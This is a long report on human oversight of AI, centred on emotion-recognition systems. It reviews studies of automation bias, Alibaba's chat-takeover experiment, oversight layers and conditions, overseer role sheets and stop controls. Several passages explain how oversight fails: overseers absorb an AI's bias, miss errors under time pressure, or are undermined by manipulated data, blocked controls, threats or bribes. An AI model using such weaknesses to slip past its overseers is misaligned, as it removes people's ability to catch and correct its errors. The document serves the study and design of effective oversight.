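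Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. That reasonably describes the average choice, but it isn't reassuring, because these professionals ignored much of the AI's advice and still absorbed its bias. In interviews, 13 of them said they put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether a decision had turned out well. In the Commission's own summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the EU Policy Lab accepts that human oversight alone is insufficient and calls for continuous monitoring of outcomes.

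The experiment is limited because adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a real job, and the professionals earned only about five euros on average. It also measured how far a biased adviser shifts a group's choices, so it doesn't show how often people catch individual errors.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that people followed biased advice much more closely. The study asked 528 online participants in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unsuitable and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate therefore had to favour one group or the other.

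Without advice, or with balanced advice, participants favoured each group about equally often. The researchers then simulated biased AI recommendations. For high-status jobs, participants favoured white candidates 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and 9% of the time when it recommended only non-white candidates. With a more moderate bias, they favoured white candidates 75% of the time when about 74% of the recommendations did so. The recommendations swayed even participants who rated them as poor.

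The four main candidates were equally good, so no single choice to follow the AI was a mistake. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience, and the task was timed. It would therefore be too harsh to call all this automation bias. The researchers discarded about a third of the rounds, leaving 1,526. Some were dropped because participants had picked the unsuitable candidate, and others because of an error in how often the AI recommended each group.

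The two experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say for certain why one group obeyed and the other didn't. A plausible but very tentative explanation is that people follow advice when they have no strong view of their own.

The professionals in Italy and Germany could see differences between applicants and had preferences about them, while the résumé screeners had to choose between evenly matched applicants. An overseer who replays an ambiguous phone call is closer to the screeners' position, and has the same difficulty noticing a bias that only shows up across hundreds of decisions.

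### Experience helps, and better software can hurt

Wrong advice misleads doctors even though they often have a strong view of their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

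*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, found that experienced physicians were less prone than medical students both to following wrong AI advice and to rejecting correct advice. On its index of automation bias, where values above 1 mean that the AI misled people towards the wrong diagnosis, students scored 1.4 and physicians with at least 11 years' experience scored 0.9. On its index of harmful aversion, which means sticking to a wrong diagnosis against correct advice, the students scored 1.1 and the physicians scored 0.68.

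Experience probably would not help as much with emotion labels. A radiologist can find out later whether a patient had cancer, but someone who reviews calls for a bank rarely learns what the callers felt. Years of such work could make an overseer faster and more confident but no more accurate.

Better software can also make human reviewers less accurate. In an early field experiment reported in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, with AI advice of varying quality. The recruiters knew which quality they were getting. Those with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and judged candidates less accurately than those with the weaker AI. This result came mainly from experienced recruiters, so experience does not reliably prevent the problem.

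Dell'Acqua explains the effect with a simple model. A recruiter uses the AI's signal to work out the probability, P, that a candidate is good, then either trusts the signal or spends effort, C, on checking the candidate properly. Checking is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C. If C is 0.1, the recruiter checks when P is between 0.1 and 0.9, and otherwise goes along with the AI. A more precise AI pushes P towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks less often. The recruiter checks everyone if the AI is useless, and has no errors to catch if it is perfect. With an AI between these extremes, the recruiter misses some errors that they would have caught with worse software.

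In the model, a proper check always gives the right answer, which Dell'Acqua admits is a simplification. It is a bad simplification for emotion labels, because listening to a call again may reveal little about what the caller felt. If so, even an attentive overseer will miss many errors, and keeping overseers alert will achieve less than it would in recruitment.

### Direct tests of emotion and lie labels

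Few of the available experiments show people an AI's emotion label and let them reject it. The most informative is in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). Participants saw twelve faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. The faces were blends of sad and happy expressions, so each set had a correct answer.

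They first collected judgements from 50 people, who classified 53% of the sets as sad when the true figure was 50%. A neural network trained on those judgements exaggerated the bias and classified 65% as sad. New participants then judged each set, saw the network's answer and decided whether to change their own.

People switched their answers in about 33% of the cases where the network's label differed from theirs, compared with 4% when they had no second opinion. Although they kept their own answers in the other two thirds of disagreements, their first answers also shifted toward "sad". They called about 50% of the sets sad before working with the network. By the last block, they called 61% sad before seeing the network's label.

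Making overseers judge before they see the AI's label may not protect them from bias. The participants judged first on every trial, and the bias still affected their judgement. The drift might be smaller for someone who can replay a whole call, since participants saw the faces only very briefly, but it might also grow over a year in the job, since the experiment covered only 300 trials. An accurate AI improved people's judgement, so seeing labels isn't always harmful.

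Futami, Yanase and colleagues (2022), in *Unconscious Other’s Impression Changer*, showed viewers a video of a person alongside an emotion score that the researchers had biased upwards or downwards. Viewers' impressions of the person's emotions, words and actions shifted in the same direction as the score. The first evaluation had only 44 participants, all students, and the researchers measured impressions rather than decisions to accept or reject a label. Still, the result suggests that an on-screen score would affect how an overseer interprets a recording.

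Lie detection has been studied in larger experiments. Lie labels resemble emotion labels because both are claims about someone's inner state, but experimenters can know which statements are lies by asking people to lie. *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each about someone's weekend plans. The study's algorithm was right 67% of the time. Unaided participants were right 46% of the time, no better than chance, and accused only 19% of writers, although they knew that half of all the statements were lies.

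When the researchers showed everyone the algorithm's label, 40% of those who saw "lie" made an accusation. In another group, participants had to request the label for five pence. About a third did, and 85% of those who then saw "lie" made an accusation. Participants who asked but were refused made accusations only slightly more often than those who had not asked, so the people who asked were not simply more suspicious. A call-centre employee who chooses to look up a caller's emotion label may therefore be especially unlikely to question it.

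*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 373 participants read statements about events such as car accidents and operations, along with a fictitious AI's verdict and confidence level. Participants moved away from "lie" verdicts much more than from "true" ones, and moved furthest when the AI was most confident.

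Part of the confidence effect could come from the rating scale, since people can disagree with a verdict at the very end of a scale in only one direction. That can't explain all of it, because "true" verdicts had the same limitation and the size of people's corrections to them did not grow with confidence.

These corrections made the more accurate AI's results worse and did not significantly improve the less accurate AI's results. The researchers measured how well the scores separated lies from truths, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The more accurate AI scored 0.90 alone and 0.76 after people adjusted its verdicts. The less accurate AI scored 0.54 alone and 0.57 with people. Loconte and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Kleinberg and Verschuere in which a model was right 69% of the time, but accuracy fell to chance when people could overrule it.

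Telling people how accurate an AI is can help. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) gave participants transcripts of an old television game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed who was genuine, saw an AI's guess and could then change their answer. An AI that was right only 20% of the time, worse than guessing, made people less accurate than they were unaided if they did not know its accuracy. The drop disappeared when they did know. An AI that was right 60% of the time helped people whether or not they knew its accuracy.

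A deployer of emotional AI would struggle to give overseers a single accuracy figure, because a model's accuracy depends on whether its answers are checked against observers' judgments or against reports from the people who had the feelings.

In *What About Automated Pain Recognition for Routine Clinical Use?*, Walter, Gruss and colleagues (2020) showed 102 clinical staff a video about automated pain recognition, then asked what they would expect from it. Their answers are useful to product designers, but they don't show whether a nurse on a night shift would reject a wrong pain score.

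### What carries over to emotion labels

An AI's errors influence the people who are supposed to correct them. This finding has recurred among HR professionals, radiologists and people looking at faces, often enough to rely on. The exact rates do not carry over from one setting to another because they depend on the task, the time available, the pay, and how often the AI is wrong.

Whether overseers wrongly accept or wrongly reject an AI's label probably depends on what the label implies. People's judgements drifted towards those of an AI that called faces sad, which accuses nobody, but people resisted an AI that called strangers liars. Overseers may therefore accept an "angry" label without much thought if it leads to an apologetic phone call, but might resist it more if it led the bank to close the caller's account. None of these experiments tested this directly.

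At best, removing automation bias returns overseers to their unaided ability. That ability is high for reading mammograms but often low for judging emotions, so an overseer with no automation bias could still miss most wrong emotion labels.

### Taking over a conversation at Alibaba

A person who takes over a conversation needs to solve the customer's problem and, with luck, calm the customer down. They can do this without knowing exactly what the customer feels. In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how well such takeovers work on Taobao, the main online marketplace of the Chinese company Alibaba.

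The experiment ran for 17 days in August 2024 and involved 647 customer-service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI that handled standardised requests, while continuing to deal with other customers themselves. The other 345 handled all their chats without the AI. After each chat, customers could rate the service from 1 to 5, and the researchers recorded whether customers came back about the same issue within seven days.

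Two automated monitors scanned the AI's chats. One looked for requests that had moved beyond what the AI could do, and its alerts led to technical escalations. The other looked for frustration or doubts about the service, and its alerts led to emotional escalations. Workers could also take over a chat on their own initiative. Any worker who took over a chat had to finish it.

The randomised comparison gives the most reliable results. Among workers who had the AI, ratings fell by 0.412 points in chats suitable for it, and those chats became about 15% shorter. Repeat contacts did not change significantly. The same workers' ratings rose by 0.091 points in chats they handled entirely themselves.

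To find out when intervention worked, Wang and colleagues matched each of 11,069 chats handled by the supervised AI with a similar chat handled entirely by a worker in the other group. The table shows how the AI chats differed from their matches. The researchers report differences in duration on a logarithmic scale, which the table converts to percentages.

| How the chat went | AI chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
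|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 4,879 | 21% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 954 | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.928 |
| Worker took over unprompted | 1,362 | 10% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.524 |
| No escalation | 3,874 | 48% shorter | No significant change | Down 0.858 |

Technical escalations made customers wait longer but left them about as satisfied as if a person had handled the whole chat. Customers were much less satisfied after emotional escalations and more likely to come back with the same problem.

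### Late alarms and reduced effort

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and effort. The frustration monitor tended to raise its alarm late in the chat, when the customer was already fed up, while technical alarms and unprompted takeovers came earlier. The researchers suggest that workers who took over when the customer was angry saw little chance of success and tried less hard. They compare this to learned helplessness, the theory that people stop trying when their efforts seem to make no difference.

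Records of what workers did after taking over fit this account. They sent an average of 8.9 messages in emotional escalations and 10.0 in technical ones. A language model that scored the transcripts rated them as proactive in 44% of emotional escalations and 57% of technical ones. They also asked fewer useful questions and offered somewhat worse solutions in emotional escalations, though their empathy scores were about the same in every type of escalation.

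Some of the other differences are less convincing. Workers contributed 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations and 65% in technical ones, but a late takeover automatically lowers that share because the AI has already handled much of the conversation. The differences in response time and the number of exchanges after the takeover were small enough to be uncertain. Angry customers may also have cut the conversation short, leaving the worker less time to be proactive. The researchers inferred the workers' motives from the transcripts and did not report asking the workers about them.

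Pay could also be part of the explanation. Workers earned a quality bonus on chats that were unsuitable for the AI, but Alibaba paid by volume alone for chats the AI could handle. This gave workers no financial reason to spend extra effort on a customer who seemed beyond help. It doesn't explain why emotional escalations went worse than technical ones, since the same pay applied to both.

### How far to trust the comparison

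Alibaba randomised the workers but not the escalations. The matching made the chats similar at the start, including the customer's mood in the first message, but could not account for what happened later. Every customer in the emotional group had become frustrated or suspicious, while many in the matched chats presumably had not. Frustrated customers give low ratings whoever is serving them. The loss of 0.928 points therefore doesn't measure the effect of the takeover, which may have helped compared with leaving the customer alone with the AI.

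Ratings also fell by 0.858 points in chats without any escalation, where no human intervened and no monitor detected a problem. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the AI's style of communication. If customers disliked dealing with the AI, it may also account for much of the loss in ratings after emotional escalations. Repeat contacts are stronger evidence that something went wrong in the emotional group, because they rose clearly only in that group.

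The evidence for early takeover also needs careful interpretation. Ratings fell less when workers stepped in unprompted than after an emotional alarm, but only 418 and 446 of the matched chats in these two comparisons had ratings. Judging by the reported margins of error, the 0.4-point difference could be due to chance. The difference of about nine percentage points in repeat contacts is much harder to attribute to chance. However, workers chose when to step in, and they may have picked the chats they thought they could save. A proper test would randomise the timing, for example by having a random half of the alarms go off at a lower level of frustration.

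The AI also dates from 2024, and fewer than a tenth of Taobao's chats were suitable for it. A current model would probably solve more requests and notice frustration sooner, which could shrink the emotional group or leave only the hardest cases in it. The part of the explanation about workers is less outdated, since workers in 2026 have no obvious reason to be more willing to take over chats with angry customers.

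The Taobao results don't show that human takeover fails in a mental health crisis, because customer service is too different from crisis care. A Taobao worker handled about three chats at once and followed a script, while a crisis counsellor expects distress, is trained for it and can give one person their full attention. Success also has to be judged differently, because a suicidal person who resents being interrupted may rate the service badly and still be safer for it.

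The timing problem is more likely to carry over. An alarm triggered only by clear signs of distress will tend to come late, which was also a weakness of China's draft takeover rule. A more sensitive alarm would come earlier but cause more false alarms.

### Specialists or mixed roles

Wang and colleagues discuss two ways of organising the supervisors, one of which is to use specialists who only watch the AI and take over when necessary. These specialists might notice trouble sooner and be more willing to deal with it. But they would spend their days with people the software had already annoyed, which could exhaust them, and they might gradually lose the skills that come from handling ordinary requests from start to finish.

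Alibaba used a mixed role, in which workers supervise the AI and also serve their own customers. This keeps up their skills. Workers with the AI also switched away from their own customers less often, which may explain why those customers gave slightly higher ratings. But a worker in the middle of another conversation can easily overlook an AI chat that is going wrong.

The experiment included no specialists, so their advantages are still conjecture. The mixed role seems a sensible default for a shop, but the case for specialists is stronger for a companion app whose users may be in danger, because a late response could have far worse consequences than a bad rating, and the employer can limit exhaustion by rotating people between tasks.

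### What a designer may assume

A designer should assume that an overseer will catch some wrong labels, miss many others and reject a few correct ones. In the earlier example of 150 alerts, suppose the overseer rejects 30% of the wrong alerts and 10% of the correct ones. These rates are invented, and a deployer would have to replace them with its own measurements. Of the 90 callers wrongly flagged as angry, 63 would still be labelled angry after the review. The 40 angry callers whom the software missed would still go undetected.

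Whether this oversight is good enough depends mostly on what happens to those 63 people. An unnecessary but polite phone call is acceptable. If they lose access to a service, the designer should choose a less harmful action or stop using the label.

In a conversation, a competent person can probably finish a task that the software could not, provided the handover comes while the user is still willing to cooperate. That person may not be able to rescue the conversation once the user has lost patience, so a frustration alarm should not be the only route to a human. Users often know that a conversation is going badly before any monitor detects it, and a visible way to ask for a person lets them act on it.

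## Choosing and equipping the human overseer

The AI Act requires deployers to appoint a competent overseer but leaves them to work out who that should be. In an opinion column, *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that many companies give the job to people they had already employed, including senior staff who lost their jobs to the software and now supervise it as contractors. Deployers would do better to write the job specification first. People are poor at catching wrong emotion labels, so a good specification relies as little as possible on the overseer's ability to read strangers' feelings, and instead on things the overseer can find out and change.

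### Three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by twenty researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, offers the most practical framework for such a specification. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which specific people have the task of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. An employee who happens to notice an odd label is therefore not performing oversight. The paper considers oversight effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

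The framework separates the task layer from the oversight layer. In a call centre that detects anger, the task layer consists of the job of ranking callers, the voice software, the employees who ring people back and the company's procedures. The matching parts of the oversight layer are the job of reducing risk, any software that helps with it, the overseers and the rules they work under. One person can have a role in both layers. For example, a radiologist who reads scans with an AI's help and overrides its mistakes is both a user and an overseer.

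Gaube and colleagues then divide the oversight layer into at least three. The table applies their division to the call centre.

| Layer | Who might do it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | An experienced call handler | Single calls and their labels | Discard a label or cancel an action |
| Systemic | A data analyst and a service manager | Patterns over weeks, such as more false alerts for one accent | Change the cut-off, order retraining or suspend the software |
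| Compliance | A data protection officer | Whether callers know about the analysis and can object | Demand evidence, require changes or end the use |

The Budapest Bank employees who chose which clients to call back worked in the real-time layer, so they could not have seen whether the software misjudged some groups more than others, and telling clients about the analysis was not their job. Missed distress and growing dependence also show up mainly in the systemic layer. A deployer who appoints only a person to approve alerts is therefore guarding against wrong labels and perhaps some harmful actions, but little else.

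Overseers in every layer repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. They also need a way to pass problems on. If the system keeps labelling callers who are hard of hearing as "angry", a call handler can help those callers by correcting each label, but only the systemic overseers can fix the cause.

The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and the diagnosis of head scans. The hiring example exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore reveal gaps in a written plan, but the researchers wrote both the template and the examples, and they did not measure whether using it reduced harm.

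### Four conditions for effective oversight

Filling every position in the table doesn't guarantee effective oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions they consider necessary and sufficient for an overseer to be effective: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

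Causal power means that the overseer's actions can make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button or an objection that nobody considers. Deleting the word "angry" from a screen is a pseudo-option if the emotion score has already moved the caller to the back of the queue. An overseer of emotion labels must be able to change the action that follows from a label and any copies of the label in other records.

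Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and identify what would reduce it. Emotional AI makes this condition the hardest to meet, since a recording may not reveal what the caller felt. But the overseer can still know that the line was noisy, that the caller mentioned being late for a train, or that the planned action would hurt somebody if the label were wrong. An overseer who is ineffective at correcting labels can therefore still be effective at preventing harmful actions, which is a good reason to build the job around preventing them.

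Self-control means the overseer can choose an action and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work dull enough to make attention drift. An overseer in their sixth hour of listening to furious callers may know what to do but no longer be able to do it.

An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. A manager whose bonus depends on short calls has a reason to accept a label that keeps difficult callers waiting.

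According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together make an overseer morally responsible. If they are right, an employer who withholds power or information cannot fairly blame the overseer when something goes wrong. Overseers seem to feel this too. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The study did not measure how many crashes they could prevent.

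The four conditions come from conceptual analysis, and calling them sufficient is a strong claim, because an overseer who meets all of them can still make an honest mistake. The conditions are more useful for finding what an overseer's job lacks than for proving that the job is sound.

### Who is qualified

Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Human Oversight of AI* that an overseer can be an expert in the task or someone trained to detect AI failures. Emotional AI complicates the choice because nobody is an expert in a stranger's feelings, but candidates can bring different knowledge of the circumstances.

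An experienced call handler or ward nurse knows the setting. A nurse, for example, knows that a certain patient always grimaces when turned in bed. A clinician can treat distress and judge whether it signals danger. A person trained to monitor the software may know little about the setting or clinical care but can recognise a bad recording or a sudden change in the software's output.

The choice of overseer should depend on what happens after the label. An experienced call handler is qualified to decide whether a customer gets an apologetic phone call. If the label could concern self-harm, a clinician or trained crisis worker has to be available. Trained monitors are well suited to systemic oversight, but they should not decide alone whether a particular person is safe.

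All overseers need training. Sterz and colleagues recommend showing trainees real system errors, which can help them recognise such errors later. According to DLA Piper, practice on scenarios is also part of a checklist on human intervention published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. For emotional AI, the scenarios should come from people who have said what they felt, because if the trainer decides which of the system's emotion labels are wrong, trainees learn to agree with the trainer.

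Overseers also need to maintain their skills. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it. A nurse who oversees a distress detector should therefore keep assessing some patients without it.

### What the overseer sees

An overseer needs the original signal, the context, a measure of uncertainty and the observed person's own account. The signal is useful partly because its quality is much easier to check than its meaning. In the hiring example from Gaube and colleagues, software scores recorded job interviews, and poor sound combined with a non-native speaker can garble the transcript and so lower the score. The hiring manager therefore gets a warning when the sound is bad or the transcript contains many errors. An emotion detector could give similar warnings about a noisy line or a covered face, and the overseer could then discard the label without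 having to decide what the person felt.

Uncertainty is harder to display accurately. Kim's *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap* (2026) explains that "sadness: 0.94" on a screen means only that the model scores that label far above the others, though it seems to mean that the software has almost certainly identified the feeling. It would be more useful to show how often people who received the same label with a similar score agreed with it. If only 40% did, the overseer should know that before acting.

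Screen layout also affects what overseers think their job is. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked twelve people with grading experience to oversee an AI that had marked student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by re-marking every answer, then realised they could not finish. They described feeling frustrated, stressed, bored or useless. One group blamed the format of the answers for drawing them back into their old habits as examiners.

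The participants then redesigned the screens on paper. They grouped unusual and borderline answers, asked for the AI's confidence and reasons, and added progress bars. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each answer because it encouraged them to mark every test. One group separated finding errors from fixing them. These ideas are sensible, but nobody tested whether the new screens helped people catch more errors.

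Some of the ideas would also work badly for emotion labels. One participant wanted to start with the AI's least confident answers. This would push confident mistakes to the end of the list, where a tired overseer may never reach them. Leaving out the accept button is risky for distress alerts, because an alert with no recorded response could mean either that the patient was fine or that nobody looked.

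### Judging first, with enough time

Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers could form their own view before seeing the AI's output, because seeing it first would steer their attention towards evidence that fits it. This is worth doing, although the drift that Glickman and Sharot found suggests it offers only partial protection.

Alerts also make it harder for the overseer to form an independent first judgement, because an overseer who knows that the software flagged a case also knows roughly what it inferred, even if the screen hides the label. To counter this, the deployer can mix in some unflagged cases without identifying them, and have the overseer write down an impression and a reason before opening the label. The unflagged cases can also reveal distress that the software missed. This procedure takes too long in an emergency, when the overseer should go straight to the person.

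Tight time limits can make every other provision pointless. An overseer with a target of one minute per alert cannot listen to all of a three-minute call and will mostly read labels instead. Sterz and colleagues note that extreme time pressure can even remove the overseer's causal power, if the chance to override the system passes before anyone can press the button.

Having too little to do is also a problem. People are bad at watching passively for long periods, as Gaube and colleagues point out, so short spells of oversight between other duties are probably better than a whole day of it. Otherwise, overseers may take shortcuts. McClune cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded AI answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading.

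### What an overseer may do alone

In the radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist can independently override a single result, while the clinical lead suspends the AI for a whole category of patients and reports the problem to the vendor. The same division of authority suits most emotional AI. A call handler should be free to discard a label, cancel an action that has not yet happened and switch off the analysis for one caller, because mistakenly overriding the AI in these ways usually does little harm.

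Distress alerts are an exception because wrongly dismissing one could leave somebody in danger. A second person should agree before an overseer closes an alert without contacting the person concerned. Systemic overseers should decide on changes to cut-offs, since they can see how many cases a change would affect. Procedures should be more formal where the risk is higher. EDPS (2026) recommends formal and fail-safe procedures where the processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and accepts lighter ones elsewhere.

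Paperwork can discourage overseers from using this authority. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand, especially if they cannot explain their doubts well. This is a particular risk with emotion labels, because "she didn't sound angry to me" looks weak in a report beside a score of 0.94. Requiring the same short note for accepting and rejecting a label would remove the incentive to accept it.

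### Protection from pressure, strain and attack

Overseers should be able to act independently and without fear of repercussions, according to Fox Rothschild's *Effective human oversight of automated decision making systems* (2025), a law firm's summary of EDPS guidance. In McClune's opinion, the systems in practice penalise the person who overrides them. Gaube and colleagues describe one way this can happen, when productivity targets reward quick acceptance of the AI's output. A contractor is in an especially weak position if their renewal depends on the manager who bought the software. Overseers should have somebody to turn to outside that manager's department, and should not be given a target for how many alerts they accept.

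Overseers also need protection from the strain of the work. One of Faas's participants felt bad about taking marks away from students, thinking the students would have kept them if the overseer had done nothing. Someone who reads a companion chatbot's conversations will face users' despair as well as their own guilt, so the strain is likely to be greater than a study of exam marking can show. Reasonable provisions include regular supervision by a psychologist and the right to hand over a case.

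Contact with colleagues should help too. One workshop group invented a "Board of Shame" for sharing odd or funny answers, and found the idea very motivating. Overseers should not share the private words of people in distress this way, but a confidential case meeting could give them similar contact with colleagues.

Outsiders may also target the overseer. Ditz and colleagues, several of whom work at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, show that an attacker can attack any of the four conditions. Manipulating data undermines epistemic access, blocking systems removes causal power, threats take away self-control, and bribes corrupt intentions. Someone who steals an overseer's login may gain all of the overseer's powers, as well as recordings of people at their most vulnerable.

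Much of the defence is ordinary security, such as encryption, simulated attacks and monitoring for intruders. The overseer's role also calls for practice in recognising manipulation, a duty to disclose conflicts of interest, and a secure channel for reporting threats, including threats from a superior.

### Giving the observed person the final say

The person who has a feeling usually knows more about it than an overseer with a recording. In the insulin example from Gaube and colleagues, the person affected is already the overseer. People with type 1 diabetes compare the pump's readings with their own symptoms, and can override a dose or switch off the automation. They can also measure their blood glucose with a finger prick, but no such test can settle a disagreement about anger.

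In *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, Kim (2026) proposes settling such disagreements in the person's favour. Kim uses the term "affective sovereignty" for the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions. Kim describes a job candidate whom a company automatically rejected after software scored her enthusiasm as low. She said she had been nervous and that restraint was a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score.

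Kim's method is to make contradicting people expensive for the system. Ordinary training penalises only wrong predictions, whereas Kim adds two further costs:

total cost = prediction error + cost of contradicting the person's own account + penalty for manipulation

While the system is running, a protocol called DRIFT checks for uncertainty, breaches of the person's preferences or other rules, and coercion. If it finds a problem, the system asks about its interpretation instead of asserting it, and the person can confirm, correct or decline it.

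Kim tested this in a simulation with ten random starting points. The Interpretive Override Score, Kim's term for the share of cases in which the system contradicted the person's own account, fell from 32.4% to 14.1%. The rate at which the system repeated a mistake after a correction fell from 36.4% to 13.2%. The trade-off was that the system deferred to the user in about 70% of decisions. No real users took part, and Kim has planned a study with 48 people but not yet conducted it.

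Even within the simulation, the main result depends on whether Kim's 14.1% is a share of all cases or only of those the system still decided, which Kim's essay does not specify. Suppose the original system decided 1,000 cases and contradicted people in 324 of them. If it had handed over 700 cases at random, it would have contradicted people in about 97 of the other 300, or 9.7% of the original 1,000, without getting any better at reading emotions. If the 14.1% is a share of all cases, DRIFT did worse than random deferral. If it is a share of the 300 cases the system still decided, there were only about 42 contradictions, and DRIFT was good at choosing which cases to hand over.

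Kim defends the 70% as a form of respect. This is convincing for a companion app, where it is natural to ask "did I understand you correctly?", at least occasionally. It is less convincing for a call centre, because a bank that has to ask 700 of every 1,000 callers how they feel might as well ask them all and do without the software. In a hospital, repeated questions would tire patients, and those who are sedated, confused or very young may be unable to answer. Some people also deny their distress out of shame, or because they intend to harm themselves and do not want anyone to stop them.

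In the later essay, Kim treats people's final say about their own emotions as a matter of standing, without claiming that they are infallible. Kim also wants the inference to be judged separately from any intervention based on it. This suggests that the people being observed should decide what a record says about their feelings, and should be able to block any action that uses an inferred emotion to their disadvantage. Staff should still have a duty to check that someone is safe. For example, a patient who says "I'm not upset" can have the label removed, but a nurse who is worried for other reasons can still sit down and talk with them.

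### A role sheet for a hospital distress detector

Suppose a hospital ward uses cameras and microphones to flag patients who may be in distress. The tool must exclude staff because of the ban on inferring employees' emotions. The role sheet below adapts the head-scan example from Gaube and colleagues. The time limit in the sheet is only a starting point for a trial.

| Item | What the role sheet specifies |
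|---|---|
| Purpose | To bring a nurse to distressed patients sooner. Nobody may restrain, sedate or discharge a patient on the basis of a label. |
| Real-time overseer | The nurse responsible for that bed, by name. The shift leader takes over during breaks. |
| Training | Experience in assessing pain and distress, plus practice on the tool's known errors, for example with facial paralysis. |
| First step | The nurse receives a request to see the patient, without a label. A few requests concern patients whom the tool did not flag. |
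| Second step | The nurse asks how the patient feels, if the patient can answer, and notes a first impression. |
| Third step | The nurse opens the label, the recording, any quality warning and the tool's past agreement with patients. |
| Time | Ten minutes free of other duties. In an emergency, care comes first and the notes can wait. |
| Powers | The nurse alone may correct a label, switch off monitoring for a patient and call a doctor. Closing an alert without a visit requires the shift leader's agreement. |
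| Patient's say | Final on what the record says about their feelings. Patients may also refuse the monitoring. |
| Support | A psychologist outside the ward's management. No targets for accepting alerts. |
| Systemic overseers | A senior nurse and a clinical safety officer, who review flagged and unflagged cases every month and may suspend the tool. |
| Compliance overseer | The data protection officer, who checks that patients know about the tool and that staff do not appear in its results. |

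One fault that could easily slip into such a sheet is shared responsibility, as in "the nurse and the on-call psychiatrist jointly respond to alerts". This encourages each to wait for the other, the problem that Gaube and colleagues found in their hiring example, even though it sounds safer than naming one person. The signs are alerts that both people opened and neither acted on, and long gaps between opening an alert and visiting the patient, particularly around shift changes. One check is to ask each of them separately who would go to the next alert. The remedy is to name one person for each alert and record a handover whenever that person changes.

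The other fault is a rule that requires nurses to file a report when they reject an alert but not when they accept one. The signs are that nurses complain to each other about false alarms but rarely log them, and that they reject alerts less often on busy shifts. Many accepted alerts will also have no effect on the patient's care, because the nurse privately thought they were wrong. A low rejection rate can mean that the tool is usually right, so before changing the rule, the safety officer should compare a sample of accepted alerts with what those patients said about how they felt.

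## Designing stop controls for users and operators

A stop control is anything a person can use to halt sensing, inference, action or conversation, and its designer has to decide which of these it halts. For example, the role sheet allows a nurse to switch off the distress detector for one patient. That switch might turn off the camera, or it might only hide the alerts while the software keeps filming the patient and scoring her face.

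### What a button can stop

| What stops | For example | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A nurse closes a shutter over the camera | Analysis of earlier recordings |
| Inference | A bank switches off its anger model | Recording of calls |
| Action | A call handler cancels a call-back | Recording, scoring and other uses of the score |
| Conversation | A user closes a chat | Storage of the chat, and messages inviting the user back |
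| Storage | A user deletes the chat history | New conversations, which create new data |
| The whole service | A provider closes its app | The same model in other companies' products |

A caller who hung up on Budapest Bank ended the conversation, but the software still analysed the recording that night.

Chatbots have similar gaps. Tech.co's *Claude AI Can Now Terminate Dangerous Interactions* reports that two models from the AI company Anthropic can close a chat with a persistently abusive user, who can then open another from the same account. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* promises continued access through the API, the interface developers use to build their own products. That access only partly preserves the model people knew. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed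 the latest version from the API four days after removing it from ChatGPT, and that the newest fixed version still available dates from November 2024.

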